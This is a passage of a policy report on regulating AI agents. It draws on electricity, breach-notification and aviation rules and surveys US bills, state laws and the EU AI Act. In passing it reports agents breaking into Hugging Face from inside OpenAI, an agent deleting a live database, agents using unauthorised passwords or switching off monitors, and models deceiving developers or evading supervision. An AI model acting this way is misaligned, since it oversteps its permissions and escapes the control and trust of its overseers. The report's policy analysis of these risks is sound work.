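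Detailed rules also go out of date. One NERC standard requires passwords of at least eight characters with three types of character. An interviewee pointed out that this excludes the long, simple passphrases that security specialists now prefer. A new standard can take two to four years because so many parties have to agree on it. There is a reason to be slow, because a badly drafted rule could make the grid less reliable, for example by bankrupting the small power stations that restart it after a blackout.

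Some newer NERC standards avoid this problem by setting a goal and leaving the method to the utility. This suits large utilities, which have specialists to work out a method. Small ones often don't know what to do, and both argue with auditors about whether their solutions are good enough. A standard for AI agents would face the same difficulty, because a small hospital would want a list of settings to copy, while a large bank would want to design its own controls.

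### Breach notification

American breach notification laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their data, but don't specify how to protect it. They are meant to encourage companies to invest in security to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, and to give victims time to protect themselves.

These laws offer the best chance to measure an effect, because states adopted them at different times. California's was the first, in 2003, and every state had one by 2018. Researchers can compare the change in states that had just passed a law with the change over the same period in states without one. The comparison avoids much of the selection problem, because a company can't choose whether its customers' state passes a law.

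*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) made this comparison using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission. With data from 2002 to 2009, it estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%, according to The Journalist's Resource's article of the same title. An earlier version of the study, using data up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%, as Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The estimate is not very reliable, since it tripled with two more years of data.

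Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, extended the period to 2019. They too found less identity theft up to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period. The laws had no detectable effect on the number of breaches or stolen records, and letting victims sue made no difference.

This study could miss a real benefit for two reasons. First, the laws force companies to reveal breaches they would once have hidden, so the true number could fall while the recorded number stays level. Second, the laws protect a state's residents wherever the company is based. National retailers had to prepare for California's law in 2003 and may have improved security for customers everywhere, including in states that researchers treat as having no law.

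Kesari (2024) compared the provisions of state notification laws by measuring each state against a weighted mix of other states. A basic duty to disclose had little effect on identity theft, and a right to sue had little effect either, as Public Citizen reports. Laws that also made companies notify a state regulator reduced it more. This makes sense, because most customers will ignore a letter about a breach, while a regulator can investigate. But *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the effectiveness of disclosure laws "far from settled", which seems right given how much the estimates vary.

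This evidence favours sending reports of incidents involving AI agents to an authority with the power and staff to act on them. A duty only to inform the public would probably achieve less.

### Aircraft software

Aviation regulators faced the problem of proving that a system almost never fails decades ago. A failure that could destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate this, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

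Regulators therefore assess how the manufacturer developed the software instead of asking for a measured failure rate. The usual standard, DO-178C, comes from the industry body RTCA, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to comply with the law. The standard sorts software into five levels by the consequences of a failure, which range from none to the loss of the aircraft.

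At the highest level of DO-178C, the manufacturer must meet 71 objectives. Engineers have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and someone other than the author has to verify much of the work. Suppose the code contains the rule "if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot pulls the lever, reverse the engines". The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Engineers can test this because a programmer wrote the rule. A language model has no list of written rules to trace or test, so agents couldn't meet DO-178C in its present form.

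Flying has become extremely safe under this system. US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. Not all of this can be credited to the software rules, because pilot training, engines, air traffic control and accident investigation also improved. The rules' own effect is hard to measure because no country ran a comparable airline industry without them.

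The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing added a system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft, and the FAA's specialists did not fully understand the change. False sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly force down the noses of two airliners, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

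The software did what its specification required, but the specification was dangerous, and good development practice can't reliably correct that. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds. Deployers make a similar assumption when they expect a busy manager to catch an agent's mistake.

Regulators would probably have to delegate safety checks on agents to developers and software companies, which have most of the expertise. But an employee who can delay a profitable product is under pressure to approve it, much as a bank is reluctant to punish its own customer. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees do these checks and made it illegal for managers to put undue pressure on them. A law for agents could include both protections from the start.

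### When compliance displaces security

An organisation has limited time and money for security, and a binding rule makes it spend some of both on whatever the auditor will check. The rule helps if that is also the most important thing to fix, but otherwise the organisation can pass the audit while becoming less secure.

In a study by Stevens and colleagues, six researchers read three American standards line by line to identify what could go wrong in an organisation that followed the text exactly. They found 148 problems.

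| Standard | Controls | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Tax agency's rules for protecting tax data | 309 | 81 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 |
| One of the NERC CIP standards | 79 | 21 |

The researchers then showed 49 of the problems to four specialists who worked with these standards. The specialists confirmed 36 from experience, considered ten plausible, and rejected three. They confirmed only one of the nine electricity problems they assessed, partly because other NERC standards cover some of the gaps. The study compared the standards with good practice rather than with what organisations would do without a standard, so it doesn't show that compliant organisations are less secure than others.

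Some of the problems are just vague wording, such as a duty to act "when feasible", but others discourage good security. The tax rules made organisations expire passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. Under PCI DSS, assessors carried out some extra checks only if a company had a particular safeguard, so a company could avoid the checks by not having it. Stevens and colleagues also learned that many electricity companies don't want to copy their logs to a separate system, partly because they could be fined over each additional device.

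The hospital could respond to a standard for agents in the same way. If it faced a penalty for every gap in its agent's log, it might record only the minimum. If the rules covered "AI agents" but not ordinary scripts, it might call its agent a script.

The effort of proving compliance is another drawback. New York City's cyber security agency had a compliance team and several technicians spend about four months preparing for a tax-data audit. Ten of Sahin and colleagues' 22 interviewees thought the security benefits of audit preparation didn't justify the effort. Lawfare makes a similar point about deadlines for fixing software flaws, since a company that meets them all may have no resources left for risks that matter more to it. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* reports George Mason University research which found that owners of industrial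 equipment can meet the major federal standards while running machinery that can't withstand an attack or a failure.

Defenders of the rules reply that many organisations would do very little without them. Lawfare's *Cybersecurity Regulation* argues that decades of relying on voluntary cooperation left essential American systems "woefully and perennially vulnerable". Even the critics in the electricity industry want to keep a baseline. Seven of Sahin and colleagues' interviewees said that small utilities need more detailed instructions, because they can't afford to work out their own.

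Both sides are largely right, but about different organisations. A checklist can distract a well-run company from better work, but a badly run company may not be doing that work anyway. Companies that deploy agents currently look more like the badly run ones, since about a third of the leaders in EY's survey couldn't stop an agent immediately. A short list of mandatory controls would therefore probably do more good than harm at first, but it would become less useful as these companies gained experience.

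Defenders can also point out that many of these faults can be fixed. Stevens and colleagues had identified that the PCI rules covered only the part of the network that holds card data, and the PCI council decided to extend them beyond it. *How to Bake Cybersecurity Regulations* (Daniels, 2023) advises regulators to place duties on the organisations best able to carry them out, avoid zero tolerance for failure, and align rules across industries. For the hospital, this would mean a single audit of its agent's permissions, with a warning and a deadline to fix a first minor fault.

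### Which conditions do agents meet?

Five conditions seem to have made rules more effective in these industries. The last column's judgement about agents is rough because it depends on the kind of failure and on what the law requires.

| Condition | Where it held | How far agents meet it |
|---|---|---|
| People can count the failures | Aircraft accidents | Well for routine errors, badly for control incidents |
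| The technology changes slowly | Aircraft, which fly for decades | Badly for models, fairly well for accounts and permissions |
| An inspector can check the controls | Payment cards and electricity | Well |
| Penalties are large enough to matter | Aviation and, to some extent, electricity | This depends on the law |
| Organisations must report incidents | Aviation | Badly so far |

Regulators can see whether flying is getting safer because nobody can hide an airliner crash and airlines know how many flights they operate. The hospital can also count wrong glove sizes, but it might never notice that its agent had read a confidential mailbox. Without reliable counts of failures and of agents in use, a government might be unable to tell, five years after introducing a standard, whether it had worked. To avoid this, it could collect incident figures from all regions or sectors, then introduce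 the rules in some before others.

The speed of change is the hardest condition to meet. NERC takes two to four years to produce a new standard, which is longer than most AI models remain in use. FERC got one standard, on monitoring internal networks, in about a year by ordering it, although one person interviewed by Sahin and colleagues doubted that people understood its effects. Rules about an agent's access should last longer, because they don't depend on the model. The 737 MAX also strengthens the case for a new review whenever a deployer gives an agent more power, even if the software is otherwise the same.

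Agents best meet the condition that controls can be inspected. The payment card figures suggest that auditors should test the agent's permissions without warning, or that software should repeat the test every day, because an announced annual visit mostly shows that the hospital can comply for that visit.

The contrast between payment cards and electricity is suggestive but weak evidence about penalties. Duke Energy's $10 million fine came to about $79,000 per violation, which is small for a company of its size, though one interviewee said it got the whole industry's attention. Aviation regulators can impose a stronger sanction by grounding aircraft. The grounding of the 737 MAX, which lasted 20 months in the US, cost Boeing far more than any fine. The equivalent for AI agents would be an order to switch an agent off until its deployer fixes the fault. That threat would be most serious for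 organisations that depend on the agent, but switching it off could also harm their patients or customers.

Penalties can also suppress information regulators need. A NERC specialist told Stevens and colleagues that utilities faced fines even for violations they had reported themselves, which gave them a reason not to look for problems. American aviation handles this better by usually sparing pilots a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA. Serious accidents still lead to a compulsory investigation. This record supports Microsoft's proposal to handle near misses separately from the serious incidents that deployers would have to report.

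A duty to report would need clear wording. Utilities must report attempts to compromise their systems, but there are hundreds or thousands of attempts a day, and all 22 people interviewed by Sahin and colleagues said it was unclear which ones count. One said a utility could report a lot of noise or nothing at all. The American agencies' definition of a near miss, which refers to a "foreseeable" risk of a control incident, could cause the same confusion. Listing specific events would be safer, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it, sending money to an account that isn't on the approved list, or switching off a monitor. The hospital's staff could recognise any of these without first deciding how serious it was.

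## Which American bodies could set binding standards?

No American body can currently write a general standard for AI agents, check compliance and enforce it. NIST has much of the technical skill but no power over companies. Regulators of banks, securities firms, electricity and health care can already bind many organisations that use agents, mostly under rules older than the technology. Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator for the companies that train the most advanced models, but they would do little about an ordinary business that gives an agent too much access.

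### NIST and its agent programme

NIST is part of the Commerce Department. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the voluntary AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February. According to NIST, the programme helps industry write standards and supports open-source agent protocols and research on agent security and identity.

NIST also wants agents to be "widely adopted with confidence", and it planned listening sessions, starting in April, about what holds back adoption in particular sectors. An advisory body can reasonably promote both a technology and its safety, but a regulator would find that harder because it sometimes has to tell companies to stop using a product.

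Since February, NIST has published work on how agents should identify themselves. With the NSA and CISA, it also published the October practices for handling incidents. It hasn't finished its control overlays for agents, the NIST documents that would be easiest to make binding. Federal agencies already have to apply controls from the catalogue the overlays are based on, so the government could probably make an agent overlay compulsory for its own systems without a new law.

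CAISI's position is less secure than NIST's. The Commerce Department created it without a specific law, and legislators keep proposing changes to it. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" instead. Another June draft would write CAISI into law, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the draft's successor, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, does not mention CAISI.

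Even the name is unsettled. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some federal agencies still haven't followed the September order to say "super intelligence". The newsletter Transformer still used "CAISI" in December, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The security agencies and the White House

CISA can order civilian federal agencies to secure their systems. In 2021, for example, it gave them deadlines for fixing software flaws that attackers were already using. The NSA has a similar power over national security systems, such as classified military networks. Together, they could quickly impose rules on most of the government's own AI agents.

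Both agencies mostly give private companies advice, but a 2022 law directs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The law covers events that endanger a system "without lawful authority", so it might not apply if an agent with permission to use a hospital's database deleted it by mistake.

The White House has gone further with developers. In September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and other companies agreed there to voluntary standards, including independent audits and safeguards against AI systems hacking other systems, according to Slashdot's *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (2026). The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since given "frontier" developers, which train the most advanced models, until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues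 report.

A task force can't fine a company unless Congress gives it that power, even if the deadline looks like regulation. The administration presumably relies on developers wanting to stay on good terms with it. That may be enough for now, since Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as amounting to approval of advanced models before release.

Informal pressure is fast, but it's a poor substitute for a rule because a developer that disagrees has no clear way to appeal, and the next administration could drop the arrangement. Hiring an auditor is only a first step. A company could meet the deadline without fixing anything, and two auditors without a shared standard could reach opposite verdicts on the same company.

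### Regulators that already supervise deployers

Unlike NIST, sector regulators can set binding standards, and they do so for organisations that deploy agents. The table lists the powers most relevant to agents.

| What the agent does | Who can act | Existing power |
|---|---|---|
| Works for a bank | The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators | Examine the bank and many of its software suppliers, order changes, and impose fines |
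| Sends orders to a stock exchange | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Require brokers to block oversized orders automatically |
| Reaches the control systems of the electricity grid | FERC and NERC | Enforce security standards with fines |
| Helps to diagnose or treat patients | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Keep an unsafe product off the market |
| Reads patient records | The Department of Health and Human Services | Require restricted access and activity records |

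Few of these rules name agents, but many apply whether a person, a simple script or an agent takes the action. The SEC's rule for brokers is the closest equivalent to a spending limit in the hospital's ordering system. Since 2010 it has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that stop orders above preset financial limits before they reach the market.

The rule's history also shows that compliance with a good design rule still needs to be checked. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. The rule was already in force, but Knight's controls were inadequate, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million the following year. An AI agent could make the same kind of mistake, and the same rule would apply.

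FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, warns in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act beyond the authority their users intended. The report adds no new duties, but FINRA can discipline firms that break its existing rules on supervision.

Bank regulators have also acted on a new technology without waiting for a law about it. In 2020 one fined Capital One $80 million after a large data breach, because the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving systems to the cloud. A regulator could fault a bank for the same reason if it gave agents access to payments without first assessing the risks. Regulators' power to examine banks' suppliers is also useful, because a small bank can't inspect its software company's agent as thoroughly as a federal examiner can.

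The rules for health care are patchier. If the hospital with the purchasing agent were American, federal rules on health records would cover any of its agents that could open patient files. These rules limit access to authorised "persons or software programs", and they require a separate identity for each user and a record of activity. They also bind software companies that handle the records for the hospital. They probably wouldn't cover the purchasing agent, because it reads suppliers' emails and stock levels, not patient files.

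It would also fall outside the FDA's rules, because a 2016 law excludes software for hospital administration, including inventory management, from the definition of a medical device. The hospital could therefore face strict rules for an agent that reads scans but none for one that can spend its money. For the products it does regulate, the FDA has a useful way to limit retesting. It can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes and let the manufacturer make them without a new review each time.

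The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills some gaps, because it can act against companies whose poor security harms consumers. It could plausibly have investigated Replit if the deleted database had held consumers' data. But the main law it enforces generally doesn't cover banks or non-profits, which run many American hospitals.

Regulators also risk losing in court when they stretch an old law. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cyber security in their inspections of public water systems. Three states and two water industry associations sued, a court suspended the policy, and the agency withdrew it in October. Since then, the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. A rule about AI agents would therefore be most likely to survive a legal challenge where Congress has clearly given a regulator power over security,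 as it has for the electricity grid, and least likely in sectors such as water.

### Buying power

The government can also impose standards through its contracts. In November 2025, the Defense Department began using new contracts to require companies that handle certain sensitive information to show that they meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. Outside assessors check the companies doing more sensitive work, and a company that lies about its compliance can owe three times what the government lost.

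The department added these assessments because self-reporting had worked badly. Contractors had promised to meet the same requirements since the end of 2017, but the department doubted that many did. A similar problem would probably arise if a contract only required a supplier to promise that its agents had restricted access. An outside test of those restrictions would be much better evidence.

Contracts work well for developers and software suppliers that want government business. They might improve products for everyone, since it's often cheaper to sell one secure version than two. But they don't bind a company that never sells to the government, and a large developer might give up a contract if meeting its conditions cost more than the contract was worth.

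Hospitals are easier to regulate because nearly all accept Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. To be paid, they must meet federal conditions, and inspectors check that they do. The conditions have to protect patients' health and safety, but the courts have read that requirement broadly. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the health department use the conditions to require that staff be vaccinated. The department could probably add a short rule on agents' permissions, which might cover even the purchasing agent, since running out of gloves endangers patients.

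The usual penalty is a demand for a plan to correct the fault. Ending Medicare payments could close a hospital, so the department rarely does it. Demanding a plan is reasonable for a first minor fault, but it gives a stubborn hospital less reason to comply.

### Three proposals in Congress

All three main federal proposals would put a new regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison from early December.

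| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Form | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Binding safety standards | No | Approval needed before release | Yes, set by the government |
| Who assesses the models | Licensed private organisations | Private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
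| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

FRONTIER has the longest public history. Its July version, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All developers of such models would have to publish reports on them, and larger developers would have more duties:

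- A large developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large developer has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body that would judge whether its precautions were adequate.

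The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaching these binding duties, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. However, developers would choose much of what they had to comply with. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but each developer would identify the level of risk at which it had to act.

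The verification organisations would have a lot of influence over the standard too. Each would propose its own tests when it applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary would decide whether those tests were adequate. Developers would then choose which organisation to hire, and would have a reason to pick a lenient one, much as Boeing had an interest in its own employees approving its aircraft.

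The July text has a good defence against this. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had spotted the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This penalises leniency, but only if someone else discovers the problem. The rule would work better if the Under Secretary also repeated a sample of the assessments.

The text also lets the Under Secretary raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from gradually coming under rules meant for large ones. But it could also leave out dangerous models, because as training methods improve, developers may need far less computing to match the capabilities of today's models.

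In the July version, Commerce could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent "catastrophic risk". For an agent that hacks other systems, this means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less measured harm, so officials would have had to show that harm on that scale was likely to follow. But OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the break-in, because any loss of control over a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident.

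After the break-in, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add containment rules (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Such rules would address the cause more directly than a power to suspend models in a catastrophe, and they would apply however much damage resulted.

MONITOR would replace the administration's informal approvals with a legal licensing system, giving developers clearer rights and obligations. But it concentrates on release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI, so a licence would need conditions on testing and internal use to prevent a similar incident.

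Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim against OpenAI.

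There are good reasons to let government staff do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could run assessments faster and more independently than a new private testing industry could. But the government would have to hire people who can test the latest models, and developers can pay them far more.

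The same analysis shows how understaffing could weaken an evaluation requirement. Under one plan it examines, CAISI must evaluate each model, but the developer may release the model if CAISI misses a deadline. The law should arguably keep the model off the market by default in that case, although an underfunded agency could then hold up useful products.

SAFE AI's main weakness is delay. Commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. None of the proposals has passed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. SAFE AI is the only one of the three main proposals with a Republican sponsor, because Rep. Jay Obernolte sponsored the July version of FRONTIER but has not joined the revised one.

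Other bills would give the power to different bodies. One from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a means of shutting them down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could stop the agents of every customer relying on the model, so hospitals would need a manual fallback even if their own agents were working properly. A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

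### What the proposals leave out

None of the three main proposals appears to place direct safety duties on ordinary deployers. FRONTIER's definitions cover companies that train frontier models, so a hospital that bought an agent would have no duties under it. The July version explicitly left states free to regulate deployers and users.

This seems to have been deliberate from the start. The June draft that preceded FRONTIER also left most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). *The Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm McGuireWoods, identifies one part that could affect many companies using AI, but that part concerned disclosure when AI contributed to mass layoffs.

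Deployers would still benefit indirectly. Better-tested models might resist forged emails more reliably, and published reports could help a hospital choose between suppliers. But the hospital would decide which accounts its agent could use, and no one would check that decision. Excess permission and plain error caused most of the real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. Most of those cases would have been too small to interest a regulator concerned with 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

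Congress could reasonably start with developers anyway. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas a new regulator couldn't inspect all the tens of thousands of organisations that use agents. The most alarming incidents also began with developers. But Congress would then need another way to deal with everyday failures.

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

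California's law, SB 53, was the first. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies and much less than FRONTIER's daily penalty.

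SB 53 makes a company keep its published promises but doesn't set a minimum level of safety. A developer with a vague framework has less to violate than one with a detailed framework, so the law could discourage precise commitments. The state could reduce this problem by publishing examples of good frameworks, or by asking developers to explain why they left out a common precaution.

California's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so it would not qualify under that part of the definition. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another part, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. The July version of FRONTIER dropped the injury requirement, which is clearly better for learning from near-disasters.

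These laws have influence beyond their states because developers usually sell the same models across the country. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. But like the federal proposals, the laws apply to the companies that build frontier models, so a state that wanted to protect its hospitals from badly configured agents would need a separate rule for deployers.

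### One regulator or many?

A central regulator would know more about models than sector regulators would. It could hire a specialised team to study how agents evade restrictions and apply the findings to every developer. If sector regulators each had to build such a team, they would compete for the same few people, and smaller agencies would probably lose.

Sector regulators know more about the consequences of an agent's actions. A bank examiner knows which payments can be reversed, and a health regulator knows which hospital systems staff can safely switch off. For a rule about what an agent can access, this knowledge matters more than knowing how the developer trained the model. Sector regulators also have inspectors, established penalties and working relationships with the companies they oversee.

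Neither approach is always faster. In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers, and the company shut down a major fuel pipeline. Within three weeks of the attack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents. It could act this fast because it already had emergency powers. The agency issued more detailed orders in July, but operators found them too rigid, and a year later it rewrote them to let companies choose their methods. The electricity industry, by contrast, usually takes years to agree on a new standard. A central AI regulator would need a new law before it could write any standards.

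Each approach also leaves a different gap. Sector regulators have little power over experiments in a developer's laboratory, where the Hugging Face attack began. No sector regulator clearly covers a network like SaaStr, which serves software entrepreneurs. A central regulator of the kind Congress is considering would cover the laboratory but not SaaStr or the hospital.

A central regulator could also become too close to the industry it regulates, especially if it sat in a department that also promotes American business. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because critics thought it couldn't both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Several sector regulators are less likely to fail in the same way at the same time. But they could issue conflicting rules, and a company that sold one agent to banks and hospitals might have to satisfy both sets.

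A central regulator should probably supervise developers, while sector regulators supervise deployers and NIST writes a common list of controls. Banks and hospitals could then use the same test of an agent's permissions, while their own regulators decided which actions needed human approval. CAISI's specialists could help examiners with problems that only someone who understood the model could explain.

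Sector regulators could start setting standards before Congress acts, at least where their existing powers are clear. Other rules would have to cover organisations without a suitable regulator. Medicare's conditions could cover most hospitals, and federal contracts could cover many software companies, but a private business such as SaaStr would probably need a state law or a broader role for the FTC.

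## Which bodies set the rules in the European Union and other countries?

The European Union has the most developed AI law, but its strictest duties don't start until December 2027 and won't cover most business agents. Older network security laws, in the EU and elsewhere, matter more for an agent like the hospital's. Australia plans a regulator for companies that train the most advanced models. Singapore and the UK have mostly relied on guidance for agents.

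### How the European method works

The AI Act borrows its method from EU rules for products such as toys and medical devices. The law states general duties, and technical standards supply the detail. Suppose a software company wants to sell European hospitals an agent that screens job applications:

1. **The Act states the duties.** Recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses, so the company must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cyber security.
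2. **CEN and CENELEC write the standards.** These two European standards organisations turn phrases like "appropriate level" into specifications.
3. **The European Commission cites each standard in the EU's Official Journal.** It then becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a company following it meets the duties it covers.
4. **The company assesses its agent.** For recruitment, it can do this itself before it signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. A medical device usually needs an independent assessor.
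5. **National authorities enforce the duties.** They can demand documents, order a product off the market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that ignores them has to prove compliance some other way. CEN and CENELEC therefore have a lot of influence over what the law means in practice, although neither is a public authority.

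Self-assessment looks like the weakest step, as it was for American defence contractors. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites an index of 30 agent products in which fewer than 10% of developers reported external safety evaluations.

Which authority supervises an AI agent in the EU depends on whether the same company built the agent and its underlying model. If OpenAI sells an agent based on its own model, the EU's AI Office supervises both. If another company builds the agent on OpenAI's model, a national authority generally supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. A national authority investigating an agent's bad hiring decision might therefore need the AI Office's help to find out whether the model caused it.

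### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no legal category for agents, and their design hardly affects how it classifies them. The same model with the same tools can be high-risk in one job and almost unregulated in another. Nannini and colleagues sort business agents into nine types:

| Type of agent | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Yes |
| Clinical | Yes, if it counts as a medical device |
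| Finance and accounting | Only if it assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Customer service | Only if it is part of credit or insurance decisions |
| IT operations | Only in critical infrastructure |
| Research | Only if it feeds into high-risk decisions |
| Coding, sales, personal assistance | Not normally |

The glove-buying agent counts as a finance and accounting tool, so the stricter rules don't apply to it. The Act's main remaining requirement is that the agent's maker ensure people dealing with it, such as a supplier's staff, know it is an AI system. The stricter rules probably don't apply to an agent that maintains the hospital's computers either, because the Act's list of critical infrastructure covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies such as water and electricity, but not hospitals.

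Coding agents are the most important omission. They caused much of the data loss in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, yet an agent that can delete a company's live database isn't normally classed as high-risk. The drafters were mostly concerned with decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. This was a reasonable priority, but it leaves out much of the damage agents have done.

Even within the listed areas, the Act exempts a system that only does a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. An agent that files applications by job title might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants wouldn't.

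A general office assistant is harder to classify because it could do any of these jobs. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertises an assistant that "handles your whole HR inbox" can't avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding recruitment in its terms.

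Suppose the exclusion is genuine, but a hospital manager uses the assistant to rank nurses anyway. The hospital has changed the system's purpose, so the law treats it as the provider, which must assess and document the system. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a 2026 amendment normally makes the original provider help by supplying documents, known limitations and technical access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The hospital would then have to meet the heaviest duties with the least information. It would do better to block the assistant's access to job applications.

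### What the draft standards would require

CEN and CENELEC are writing seven main standards for high-risk systems. In April 2026 six were still confidential drafts, so Nannini and colleagues mostly used the Act to work out what the standards would need to contain.

The Act requires systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. The paper argues that an agent's records should separate its actions from its user's and include regular snapshots of its tools, memory and rules. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether an odd decision came from ordinary randomness or a lasting change in behaviour.

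The Act requires that a person be able to monitor, override and stop the system. Nannini and colleagues think instructions to the model can't guarantee this, because training may have rewarded it for evading supervision. They too want limits outside the model, and approval before irreversible actions where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

They also suggest making approval less disruptive by having the software hold only the steps that depend on the disputed action. If a recruitment agent was about to reject a nurse, for example, the rejection email would wait for a manager's approval while the agent scheduled interviews with other candidates.

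The Act requires systems to withstand errors and perform consistently, and providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions. Meeting these requirements is difficult because researchers don't yet have validated ways to test groups of agents that work together. A separate draft on cyber security should be easier to apply. According to the paper, the draft gives the example of an email assistant that should be able to read messages but not send or delete them, which is ordinary least privilege.

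European law also requires an AI system to be reassessed after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An agent that chooses among documented tools in ways the provider foresaw and tested hasn't been substantially modified, but one that retrains itself on users' data may have been.

Gradual drift is difficult to assess because it's hard to say when the modification happened. Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on which candidates managers liked, and after six months the notes lead it to favour one nursing school, though nobody updated the software. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't satisfy the Act if its drift can't be traced. This is their interpretation, not a court ruling, and the duties it relies on have since been postponed. If authorities adopt this interpretation, developers will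 have to log such an agent's memory thoroughly or remove the memory.

### Late standards and later deadlines

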